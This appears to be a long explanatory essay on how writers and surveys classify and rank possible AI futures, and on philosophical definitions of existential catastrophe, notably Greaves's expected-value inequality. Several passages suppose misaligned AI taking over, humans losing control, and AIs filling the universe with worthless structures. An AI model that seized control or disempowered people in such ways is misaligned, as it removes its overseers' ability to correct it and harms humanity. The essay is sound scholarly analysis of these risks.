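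Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive web chart, places 26 ways for humans and AI to coexist on two axes, one for how much control humans keep and one for how well they fare. Most of the 26 involve giving up control. The separate axes make it possible to classify a future with happy but powerless people without deciding how much happiness makes up for how much lost power. But the vertical axis covers only human wellbeing, which leaves out what happens to AIs or to the rest of the universe.

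### Scales from best to worst

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, proposed an explicit scale of value with seven bins. They defined most of the bins with a benchmark future. The benchmarks refer to the cosmic endowment, excluding anything that advanced aliens already defend.

Soares then estimated how likely each bin would be in four scenarios: humans with well-aligned superintelligence, humans who somehow never build advanced AI, a random alien species that takes over with its own superintelligence, and misaligned AI built by humans. For humans without advanced AI, he gave two sets of odds, one that includes the chance of alien interference and one that assumes no aliens or alien AI ever interfere. The odds are shown here as rounded percentages.

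| Bin | Benchmark | Humans without advanced AI | The same, with no aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 3% | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Loses more than 5% of that value, but at least as good as filling reachable space with computers running glorious civilisations of human-level minds, whose lives are more fulfilling and contain far less pointless misfortune | 15% | 68% |
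| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the same space with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, but with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of Strong Dystopia | 3% | 1% |
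| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as is physically possible | About 0 | About 0 |

The columns differ so much because Soares thought humans without superintelligence would probably lose out to someone who had it. He gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower humans, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control.

Soares expected misaligned AI from Earth to fill the reachable universe with tiny, worthless molecular structures, the standard example of Unconscious Meh. He thought a random alien species would do considerably better, and fully aligned superintelligence better still. He gave Strong Dystopia a probability below 0.5% in every scenario. These were his off-the-cuff guesses in 2022, and he offered them only because rough numbers are more informative than words such as "likely".

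The names of the bins can mislead. "Pretty Good" describes a universe full of happy people, which is a very high standard. Soares and Bensinger don't specify a theory of value, so readers have to supply their own. If value grows with scale, an Abundant Liberal World confined to Earth would fall far short of Pretty Good and land in Conscious Meh, even though its hundred billion inhabitants would reject that label. Someone who thinks value doesn't grow with scale could place the same world much higher.

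Sean Herrington's *Ranking the endgames of AI development* combines a decision tree with a ranking. He asks, among other things, whether a major catastrophe happens, whether anyone creates superintelligence, whether AI takes over and whether it kills everyone. His twelve classes, from best to worst, are these:

1. Society sets the values of a superintelligence that also respects animals and perhaps AIs.
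2. Many people or groups control superintelligences.
3. Humanity never builds superintelligence.
4. Society sets the values of a superintelligence that benefits only humans.
5. Superintelligence serves the company or government that made it.
6. AI is misaligned but doesn't take over.
7. AI takes over, with good results for humans.
8. AI takes over, and humans are worse off than today.
9. A major catastrophe sets civilisation back for at least a century.
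10. Everyone, or nearly everyone, dies.
11. Humans survive under AI but would rather be dead.
12. AI deliberately maximises human suffering.

Extinction is only the third worst of these outcomes. Herrington and Soares accept that some futures are worse than having no people, whereas Bostrom's and Ord's lists of catastrophes include extinction and dystopia without ranking them.

Herrington and Soares disagree about how good a future without superintelligence would be. Herrington ranks it third, above a future in which aligned superintelligence serves only humans, partly because factory farms might continue in the latter. Soares thinks that permanently giving up superintelligence would probably make the future orders of magnitude worse than it could have been. Herrington's main standard, average happiness, doesn't depend on how many galaxies civilisation reaches.

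In reply to a comment, Herrington says that people living under an AI takeover would probably find it very hard to tell his seventh, eighth and eleventh classes apart, because misinformation would be widespread. He keeps the classes separate because they differ so much in moral worth.

People also disagree about whether anything in the middle of such a scale matters. *p utopia is more important than p doom* distinguishes utopia from an outcome in which superintelligence follows normal human values, and concludes that the second outcome "hardly contributes" to the expected value of the future compared with utopia. One commenter thought the second outcome would be a big win. Both views can be right if the commenter is comparing that outcome with extinction or the present.

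### What AI researchers expect

Surveys have used a simpler scale. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to divide their probability between five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, which the survey defined as "existential catastrophe". On average, the experts gave the two bad categories a combined probability of about one in three.

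Later surveys kept the five-step scale but changed the label for the worst outcome. A 2016 survey of AI researchers, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gave human extinction as the example of an "extremely bad" outcome. The median probabilities were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These sum to 80% rather than 100% because each median was calculated separately.

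The change of label could affect how people answer. A respondent who thinks humans will survive as powerless pets might classify that outcome as an "existential catastrophe" but hesitate to group it with human extinction.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known survey, which took place in October 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, and elsewhere received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Nearly all the questions matched those of the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the answers can be compared over time (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

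Of these researchers, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. But 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

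In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of such wide spreads because he thinks great uncertainty is wise, but he argues that expecting a middling or neutral outcome "makes little sense". If he is right, the median researcher in 2016 gave a neutral outcome far too high a probability, at 20%. But "neutral" can mean that little changes, or that large gains and large losses roughly cancel out. His objection is much stronger against the first meaning than the second, which would cover many futures that people find hard to classify.

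*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 survey also included a separate question on the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

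AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four variants of the question about extinction or something similarly bad. Three had a median answer of 5%. The fourth, which asked only about catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10%. No consistent person could think that narrower outcome more likely than catastrophe from AI in general, but different people answered the two questions. Differences in wording or in who answers can evidently shift the median by five percentage points, which is a reason not to read much into small changes.

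AI Impacts ran the newest comparable survey, the next in its series, with 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published it in 2026. According to Globaia, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10%. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to a range of issues, partly to find out whether the loudest public voices represent the field.

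In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart caution that experts in a subject are not necessarily skilled forecasters, so people who know how AI works may not be good at predicting what society will do with it. They also found that more than half of respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern. Those worries fit best in the categories between neutral and extremely bad, which public discussion of the survey mostly ignores.

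AI systems now give answers similar to those of the researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence about the actual risk, because the models probably all learned from much the same human writing.

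### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

People often give a p(doom), an informal term for the probability that advanced AI will end badly. Globaia sorts published estimates by the outcome they cover and finds at least four: AI kills everyone, AI ends or permanently subjugates humanity, humans lose control of AI, or things simply go very badly.

Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, 15% to the Protected Minority, 5% to an Enforced Dictatorship with human rulers, and 75% to good futures in which people remain in charge. Their probability of extinction is 5%, and their probability that humans lose control to AI is 20%. Their probability that things go very badly is 10% if they find the Protected Minority acceptable and 25% if they don't. They could report any of these figures as their p(doom).

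Public estimates of AI risk also differ in which outcomes they count. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction caused by AI, although the term usually covers other existential catastrophes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and a range of 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A war that killed a billion people might fit that description but still leave the long-run future open.

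News coverage can further blur the distinction between loss of control and extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which might lead to extinction but might also lead to the Protected Minority.

The bar for catastrophe can also be much lower than in any of these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, defined a catastrophic outcome as something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing one within five years under business as usual. Civilisation could recover from many such events, so we can infer almost nothing about its end state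 from these probabilities.

Estimates also cover different periods. An Anthropic safety researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave an estimate for the next ten years. The AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment in general had no date. Globaia converts dated estimates into constant yearly risks to compare them.

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. The same 10% spread over the 75 years to the end of the century is about 0.14% a year. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year.

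Some estimates also depend on conditions that people leave out when they repeat the number. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two high estimates of the chance of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expected governments to act could accept Williams's figure and still have a much lower p(doom) overall. The five-step survey question is also conditional, since respondents must assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task.

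Survey answers may also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the 2023 question before the event began. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and the organisers had slightly changed the wording.

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting specific events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. People can check such a forecast without agreeing on what doom means. But to combine many such forecasts into a verdict on the long-run future, they would have to decide how bad each event would be.

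### Where the Protected Minority lands

These schemes differ in three main ways. Tegmark mostly describes futures, whereas Soares and Bensinger evaluate them. The baseline for judging a future good or bad may be an empty universe, the present, or a world without advanced AI. Some schemes include a middle category, while others separate only catastrophe from everything else.

The Protected Minority, comfortable but powerless, tests all three.

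| Scheme | Describes or evaluates | Zero point | Middle category | Protected Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Both | None; a drastic loss of potential marks a catastrophe | No | Flawed realisation, unless the AIs use the rest of the universe well |
| Ord | Mostly evaluates | None; as for Bostrom | No | Dystopia if the lost potential decides it; perhaps no catastrophe if "terrible" means terrible to live in |
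| Tegmark | Describes | None | No ranking, so no middle | Benevolent dictator if people approve, zookeeper if they are miserable |
| Aaronson and Barak | Describes, then evaluates | Roughly the present, where civilisation continues | Only AI-Fizzle | Singularia |
| Globaia | Describes control, evaluates wellbeing | None | A continuous range | High wellbeing, low control |
| Soares and Bensinger | Evaluates | An empty universe | Yes, the two Meh bins | Unconscious Meh if the AIs build worthless things; higher if they build something good |
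| *Ranking the endgames of AI development* | Describes, then ranks | Being dead; life in 2025 | Yes, several | Seventh of twelve |
| Five-step survey question | Evaluates | No overall effect on humanity | Yes, "neutral" | Good or extremely good, if welfare decides it |
| Survey question on extinction or disempowerment | Mostly describes | None | No | Doom, if the loss of control is severe enough |

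The last two rows come from the same survey. In 2023 its example of an extremely good outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, which would occur in the Protected Minority future. A researcher who expected this future could therefore consistently give high probabilities to both an extremely good outcome and permanent disempowerment comparable to extinction.

The three schemes also require different evidence. Choosing between Tegmark's benevolent dictator and his zookeeper depends on how the humans feel about their lives. Herrington's ranking depends on how those lives compare with life in 2025. The choice among Soares and Bensinger's bins depends almost entirely on what the AIs are doing in other galaxies, because that would determine nearly all the value at stake.

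## When does a lasting state count as an existential catastrophe?

Most writers agree that human extinction would be an existential catastrophe. They have found it harder to classify bad futures in which people survive. Philosophers have revised the definition several times since 2002, often because someone thought of a case it handled badly. Many of these cases involve a permanent dictatorship, so the Enforced Dictatorship is a useful test for each version.

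### Why extinction is not enough

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, like this definition because it is easy to understand, but describe a case it misses. A totalitarian regime takes control of Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime lasts thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although the takeover did most of the damage.

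The simple definition also covers too much. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, because the universe will run out of usable energy. Only premature extinction can therefore be a catastrophe. It also would not matter in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species or moved to other planets. Even an AI that felt nothing could replace humanity without catastrophe if it went on to create many beings with good lives. Greaves thinks the best definition based on extinction is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

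The death of every human might not meet that definition, since intelligent life could evolve again. Grilo (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a commentary on Greaves's paper, supposes that an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs wipes out humanity. Grilo estimates only a 0.05% chance that no other intelligent species would evolve in the billion years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. This assumes that a new intelligent species would take 132 million years to evolve on average, twice the time since the last such impact, but a single interval is weak evidence for an average. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, thinks a replacement is very far from certain, and adds that a new intelligent species might lack the qualities that we have reason to value.

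### A slight chance of escape

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of developing in a desirable way. This definition handles the supervolcano case well, because humanity loses its potential when the regime takes control.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change one detail and give humanity a slight chance of escaping from the regime. Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. It would be odd to deny that it is, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as the others. But if it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, then the loss was not permanent.

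In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post written for the group Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that this includes cases with a remote chance of recovery. Ord leaves the threshold vague, but a state counts only if very little of humanity's potential remains. This leaves open how to measure potential.

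Greaves considers three ways to define humanity's potential. One is that it could be the value of the best future that is still possible. If people have a 1% chance of overthrowing the Enforced Dictatorship, the best future is still possible, so by this measure the takeover has not reduced humanity's potential. Strictly speaking, even extinction would not reduce it, because a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom.

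Potential might instead mean how well things would probably go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. But many of the scenarios people worry about are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well. In the Enforced Dictatorship, for example, the rulers would step down if everyone did the right thing, so this definition could imply that humanity still has high potential there.

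The remaining option is expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. A 1% chance of escape then counts for 1% of what escape would be worth. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is another name for expected value.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. Let extinction have a value of 0 and a best feasible future, one of the very best that could realistically happen, a value of 1. Suppose the future has an expected value of 0.5 before the takeover, life under the dictatorship is worth 0, and people have a 1% chance of regaining their old prospects. The takeover then reduces expected value to 0.005, a loss of 99%.

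If the rulers later remove the last chance of escape, the remaining 0.005 disappears too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count this as a second existential catastrophe because it destroys everything that was left, even though the loss is only about a hundredth as large as the loss from the takeover.

If people escape instead, expected value rises from 0.005 back to 0.5. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an existential eucatastrophe, and the chance of such an event an existential hope. "Eucatastrophe" is J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, because Earth's future may have become worth much more once life existed.

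Preventing a catastrophe and bringing about a eucatastrophe are sometimes the same thing, as Greaves shows with an abstract model. Suppose the world will settle into either the Abundant Liberal World, worth 0.8, or the Enforced Dictatorship, worth 0. If the two are equally likely, expected value is 0.4. Securing the liberal world would double that, while the dictatorship would reduce it to zero. But if the liberal world is already 95% likely, expected value is 0.76, and securing it adds only about 5%. The dictatorship would still be an existential catastrophe, but avoiding it would no longer be a eucatastrophe.

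### Judging afterwards or in advance

A definition could also depend on how much value the future actually loses, which nobody can know until much later. Under such a definition, the people of the Enforced Dictatorship could not be sure that they had suffered an existential catastrophe. If the regime unexpectedly collapsed after 40 years and the world recovered, they would not have suffered one.

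Greaves thinks this is a reasonable way to use the term. People would still have strong reason to prevent such a takeover, since it would probably be a catastrophe. But some trivial acts would count as catastrophes too. Suppose you help someone across the road, which slightly changes the timing of other people's lives and therefore which children they have. A century later, one of the people born as a result sets up a permanent dictatorship. Your help would then count as an existential catastrophe, because it led to the loss of most of the future's value.

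One response is to count only harm that is part of the event itself. This rule would count the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, but not a dictatorship that came about a century later because someone was helped across a road. But almost all the harm from extinction or a permanent takeover also comes later, so the rule would exclude the cases the term is meant to cover. Another response is to count only harm that someone could have predicted, which is already close to using expected value.

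Judged by expected value, the dictatorship that collapsed after 40 years can count as an existential catastrophe when it began, and its collapse as a eucatastrophe. Greaves likes this description because it explains why preventing the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, even though things turned out much better than anyone had reason to expect.

### When nobody knows that the regime is permanent

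Expected value depends on probabilities, and people with different information will assign different ones. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, meaning how likely things are given the evidence a particular person has at a particular time.

Defining an existential catastrophe as a sudden, severe worsening of those probabilities raises two problems. The first is that extinction would leave nobody whose probabilities could change. The second arises in a case that Greaves calls Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes, but powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this.

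Suppose someone leaks proof of this to the public. People's expectations collapse that day, but the leak has not made their future any worse. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened at the takeover and the leak only revealed it.

The definition gives this result only if it compares the future's expected value before and after we suppose that an event happens, whether or not anyone notices it. We can suppose this in two ways, which give different answers about the leak.

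The first is conditioning, which means updating on the event as new evidence. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, in which case the future is worth 0, and a 90% chance that they will recover, in which case it is worth 0.5. The expected value is 0.45. If documents like the leaked ones are genuine 95% of the time, then after the leak the chance of recovery is 5% and the expected value is 0.025. That is a loss of about 94%, so the leak itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

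The second is counterfactual imaging, which means asking what would follow if the event happened, while keeping fixed everything the event doesn't cause. A leak can't make a regime permanent, so the regime is still permanent only in the 10% of cases where it already was. In the other 90%, the documents are forgeries. Expected value stays at 0.45, so the leak is not a catastrophe. Philosophers use the same distinction in decision theory to separate actions that cause good results from actions that are only a sign of them.

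Greaves uses imaging in her formal definition. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>C</sub>] > *a*(*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>X</sub>])

Here *V* is the value of the future, and *p* represents the evaluator's initial probabilities. *E*[*V*, *p*] is the expected value of the future given those probabilities, and *p*<sub>C</sub> is what they become after imaging on *C*. *X* is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and *a* is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for *a* but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The left side is the expected value that *C* destroys, and the right side is the fraction *a* of the expected value that extinction would destroy.

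The result can depend on how someone describes the event. Say expected value is 0.5 before the takeover, and people think any dictatorship would have a 10% chance of being permanent. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" then lowers expected value to 0.45, a loss of only 10%. Imaging on "a permanent dictatorship takes over" lowers it to 0. Only the second description makes the takeover an existential catastrophe, although both describe the same event.

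Past events also pose a puzzle. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it ever since. For someone in 2023, the takeover is already part of the evidence, so supposing that it happened does not lower expected value. Greaves answers that the takeover *was* an existential catastrophe, relative to the probabilities people had before it.

Objective chances would avoid both problems, and they are what Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind. The chance that a dictatorship will last can be close to 100% even if nobody suspects it. But if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the chance of the future that actually happens is always 100%, and no event ever changes it. Greaves therefore considers chances at a higher level, such as the even chance that a coin will land heads. John F. Kennedy was talking about this kind of chance when he put the risk of all-out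 nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "between one out of three and even". But different higher-level theories, such as psychology and political science, might give different chances, and it is not clear which to use, so Greaves slightly prefers probabilities based on evidence.

### The same state can be a loss or a gain

Suppose the world settles permanently into a comfortable state worth 0.1. If the future's expected value was 0.5 beforehand, it has fallen by 0.4, or 80%. This is an existential catastrophe if *a* is 0.5 but not if *a* is 0.9.

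Now suppose the world was in great danger and expected value was only 0.05. Settling into the same state would double it. Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to, or greater than, the previous expected value, so this would count as one.

| Expected value beforehand | Effect of settling into a state worth 0.1 | Catastrophe if *a* = 0.5? | Catastrophe if *a* = 0.9? |
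|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Loses 87.5% | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | Loses 80% | Yes | No |
| 0.15 | Loses 33% | No | No |
| 0.05 | Gains 100% | No; a eucatastrophe | No; a eucatastrophe |

Settling into a state worth *s* is an existential catastrophe only if expected value was previously above *s*/(1 − *a*). For a state worth 0.1, this threshold is 0.2 if *a* is 0.5, and 1 if *a* is 0.9. Expected value can't exceed 1, the value of a best feasible future, so if *a* is 0.9, a state worth a tenth of the best can never be an existential catastrophe.

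"Catastrophe" therefore describes a change relative to what the world could previously expect, whereas "bad state" describes how things are. Two civilisations could live in identical comfortable worlds for a million years, one after a catastrophe and the other after a lucky escape. Likewise, if the Enforced Dictatorship took over just in time to prevent certain extinction, and life in it were slightly better than nothing, the takeover would be a gain rather than a catastrophe.

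Bostrom would describe this last case differently. He says one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. Because he measures the loss against what humanity could achieve, the dictatorship could still be an existential catastrophe for him, but one that people should welcome. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that, by that standard, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe.

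If loss is measured against potential, an existential catastrophe doesn't require a visible disaster. Ord says that locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could have achieved far more. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his comparison to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term results may be terrible. If loss is measured by expected value, such a case is harder to classify, because there may be no event that caused the loss. Greaves suggests that the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet might be a eucatastrophe, while never building one would not be a catastrophe, because it is not an event.

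Some permanent losses are too small to count as existential catastrophes but still matter a great deal. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which governments could form a strong world government to prevent terrorists from using advanced bioweapons. This would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable forever. A 5% loss is far below any threshold for an existential catastrophe. But the future would keep only 95% of its value with the world government, compared with an expected 99% without it. Someone who considered only existential catastrophes would therefore choose the worse option.

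Forethought suggests paying attention to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarises the argument, thinks cases like the world government may be unusual, because most harmful lock-ins might leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible and so be existential catastrophes anyway. But the value of a dictatorship is hard to guess, since Forethought notes that a dictator with permanent control could produce anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. The Enforced Dictatorship is a catastrophe because of what its rulers are likely to do with their power, and on some moral views also because of how they got it.

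### The techno-utopian objection

None of these definitions specifies what value is. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that researchers usually fill this gap with what it calls the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines three beliefs: that enhanced or digital successors to humans could have much better lives than ours, that total wellbeing should be as large as possible, and that effects on the very distant future can matter more than anything else.

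The effect is clearest for peaceful societies that stop advancing, which Bostrom classes as permanent stagnation. Cremer and Kemp object that this puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable life in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone soon, which they think many people would find hard to accept. Arepo (2022) makes a similar complaint in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*. If everyone adopted an ethic that didn't require creating as many happy people as possible, and so chose to live happily on Earth until the Sun died, this would count as an existential catastrophe that nobody alive would notice. Arepo strongly supports maximising total wellbeing, but doesn't want that view built into the terminology.

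Cremer and Kemp say that few people hold the techno-utopian view. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that this doesn't show that the view is wrong, but they worry that a small and powerful group could use it to decide which risks everyone else should take.

They also see a problem with the order of Ord's plan, in which humanity first reduces existential risk to a low level and then holds a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. People can't identify threats to their potential until they have some idea of what it is. Reducing risks also involves choices between values. Someone who hopes to overcome human biological limits will see slower technological progress as a danger, while others may see danger in faster progress.

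Expected value need not be techno-utopian, which is part of the answer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. Someone who values a peaceful, sustainable Earth at 0.9 can use that number in Greaves's inequality. If expected value is 0.5, settling into such a world is then a large gain. Cremer and Kemp agree that the later definitions are neutral in theory, but object that the people who use them keep describing humanity's potential in terms of advanced technology and space settlement. They add that this is harder to notice with an abstract definition than with Bostrom's explicit one.

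Bostrom uses a simplified utilitarian theory for most of his argument, but says that other moral views also support preventing existential catastrophes. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for knowledge and a more just society. An existential catastrophe would end or badly damage that project. Bostrom also argues that if we don't yet know what the best futures are, we should keep our options open and become better at recognising value. His earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), describes the harm partly as a drastic reduction in people's ability to live the sort of life they aspire to.

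These replies work better for some catastrophes than for others. Adams's shared project gives people a reason to prevent extinction, and probably to prevent the Enforced Dictatorship too, since its rulers could stop the pursuit of both justice and knowledge. A peaceful society that stays on Earth is much less clearly a comparable failure. As Cremer and Kemp put it, such arguments explain why different moral theories should care about extinction, but not why they should agree that most value lies in the distant future.

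Surveys don't show clearly how unusual the standard is. *The psychology of existential risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), which describes several studies of public opinion, reports that most people treat long-term consequences as the key consideration when they assume that the future will be extraordinarily long and good. This suggests that many people might accept the reasoning if they shared the assumption. But most people have not thought much about extinction, and the researchers concluded that views about it may be unstable, since small changes of wording can shift them.

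Cremer and Kemp also complain that nobody has said how severe a loss has to be. Greaves gives figures for *a*, but considers some vagueness desirable because the concept is vague. That is a good answer for a philosophical definition, but it doesn't help risk analysts who have to decide whether a loss of 80% counts as an existential catastrophe.

### Could a definition leave values out?

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of what might cause extinction or a global catastrophe from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Scientists could then estimate how likely an event is without first agreeing on how bad it would be. They suggest starting the ethical work with dystopias that most moral theories would reject. The Enforced Dictatorship would be an obvious candidate.

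A purely descriptive definition would use no moral terms. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have both suggested to Greaves that this could be an advantage, for instance in some scientific settings where people discourage explicit moral language. Greaves is not convinced. The only existing definitions of this kind cover premature extinction and leave out the dictatorship. Someone could add "or a permanent global dictatorship", but only because they already believed that such a regime would be about as bad as extinction. People with other moral or factual beliefs would want a different list.

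Greaves sees a use for some descriptive conditions, and prefers a definition in which the loss of expected value has to be permanent as well as large. To show why, she imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world returns to normal. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. But the catastrophes that people actually worry about would make things worse throughout the future.

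The loss under the dictatorship described earlier can count as permanent despite the slight chance of escape. It is permanent in the relevant sense if, at the time of the takeover, people should expect every later period to be worse than it would otherwise have been. A 1% chance of escape makes little difference to that expectation.

### If extinction would not be so bad

Greaves's inequality measures every loss against extinction. This works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral views deny.

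Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist are not worse off. On a simple version of this view, painless extinction would be bad mainly because everyone now alive would lose the rest of their life. The right side of the inequality is then much smaller, and a war that killed most people alive today could count as an existential catastrophe even if civilisation fully recovered. But advanced technology might make people's lives extremely long. Bostrom argues that even a person-affecting view should then consider the very long run, because people alive today might still be alive to benefit from it.

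Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On such a view, the future might have a negative expected value, which would make extinction an improvement. The inequality then gives absurd results. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the future has an expected value of −0.1, and *a* is 0.5, so the right side is −0.05. An event that changed nothing would cause a loss of 0, which is greater than −0.05, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Extinction would not count, because it would cause a loss of −0.1, which is less than −0.05.

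Views that don't start with suffering can also imply that humanity's survival has negative expected value. Forethought considers one in which there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad. If a wonderful society on Earth is already close to that limit, spreading it to other stars adds little. But filling the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as that society is good, so a chance of this above about 1 in 10²² would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

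Greaves expects people who hold such views would still want a word for the Enforced Dictatorship and call it a catastrophe. They would need to measure it against something other than extinction, and the right comparison would depend on why they thought extinction was not so bad. If they thought so because humans harm animals, for example, they could count only the value of the human lives that extinction would prevent.

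## How good must a future be to count as close to the best?

To say that the Abundant Liberal World is worth 0.8, we need a way to measure how good a future is. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought do this with gambles. Here, the choice is between the Abundant Liberal World for certain and a gamble that leads to a best feasible future with probability *p* and to extinction otherwise. The gamble looks better when *p* is close to 1 and worse when *p* is close to 0, so at some point in between, the two options are equally good. The value of the Abundant Liberal World is *p* at that point.

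If extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, as before, the gamble's expected value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

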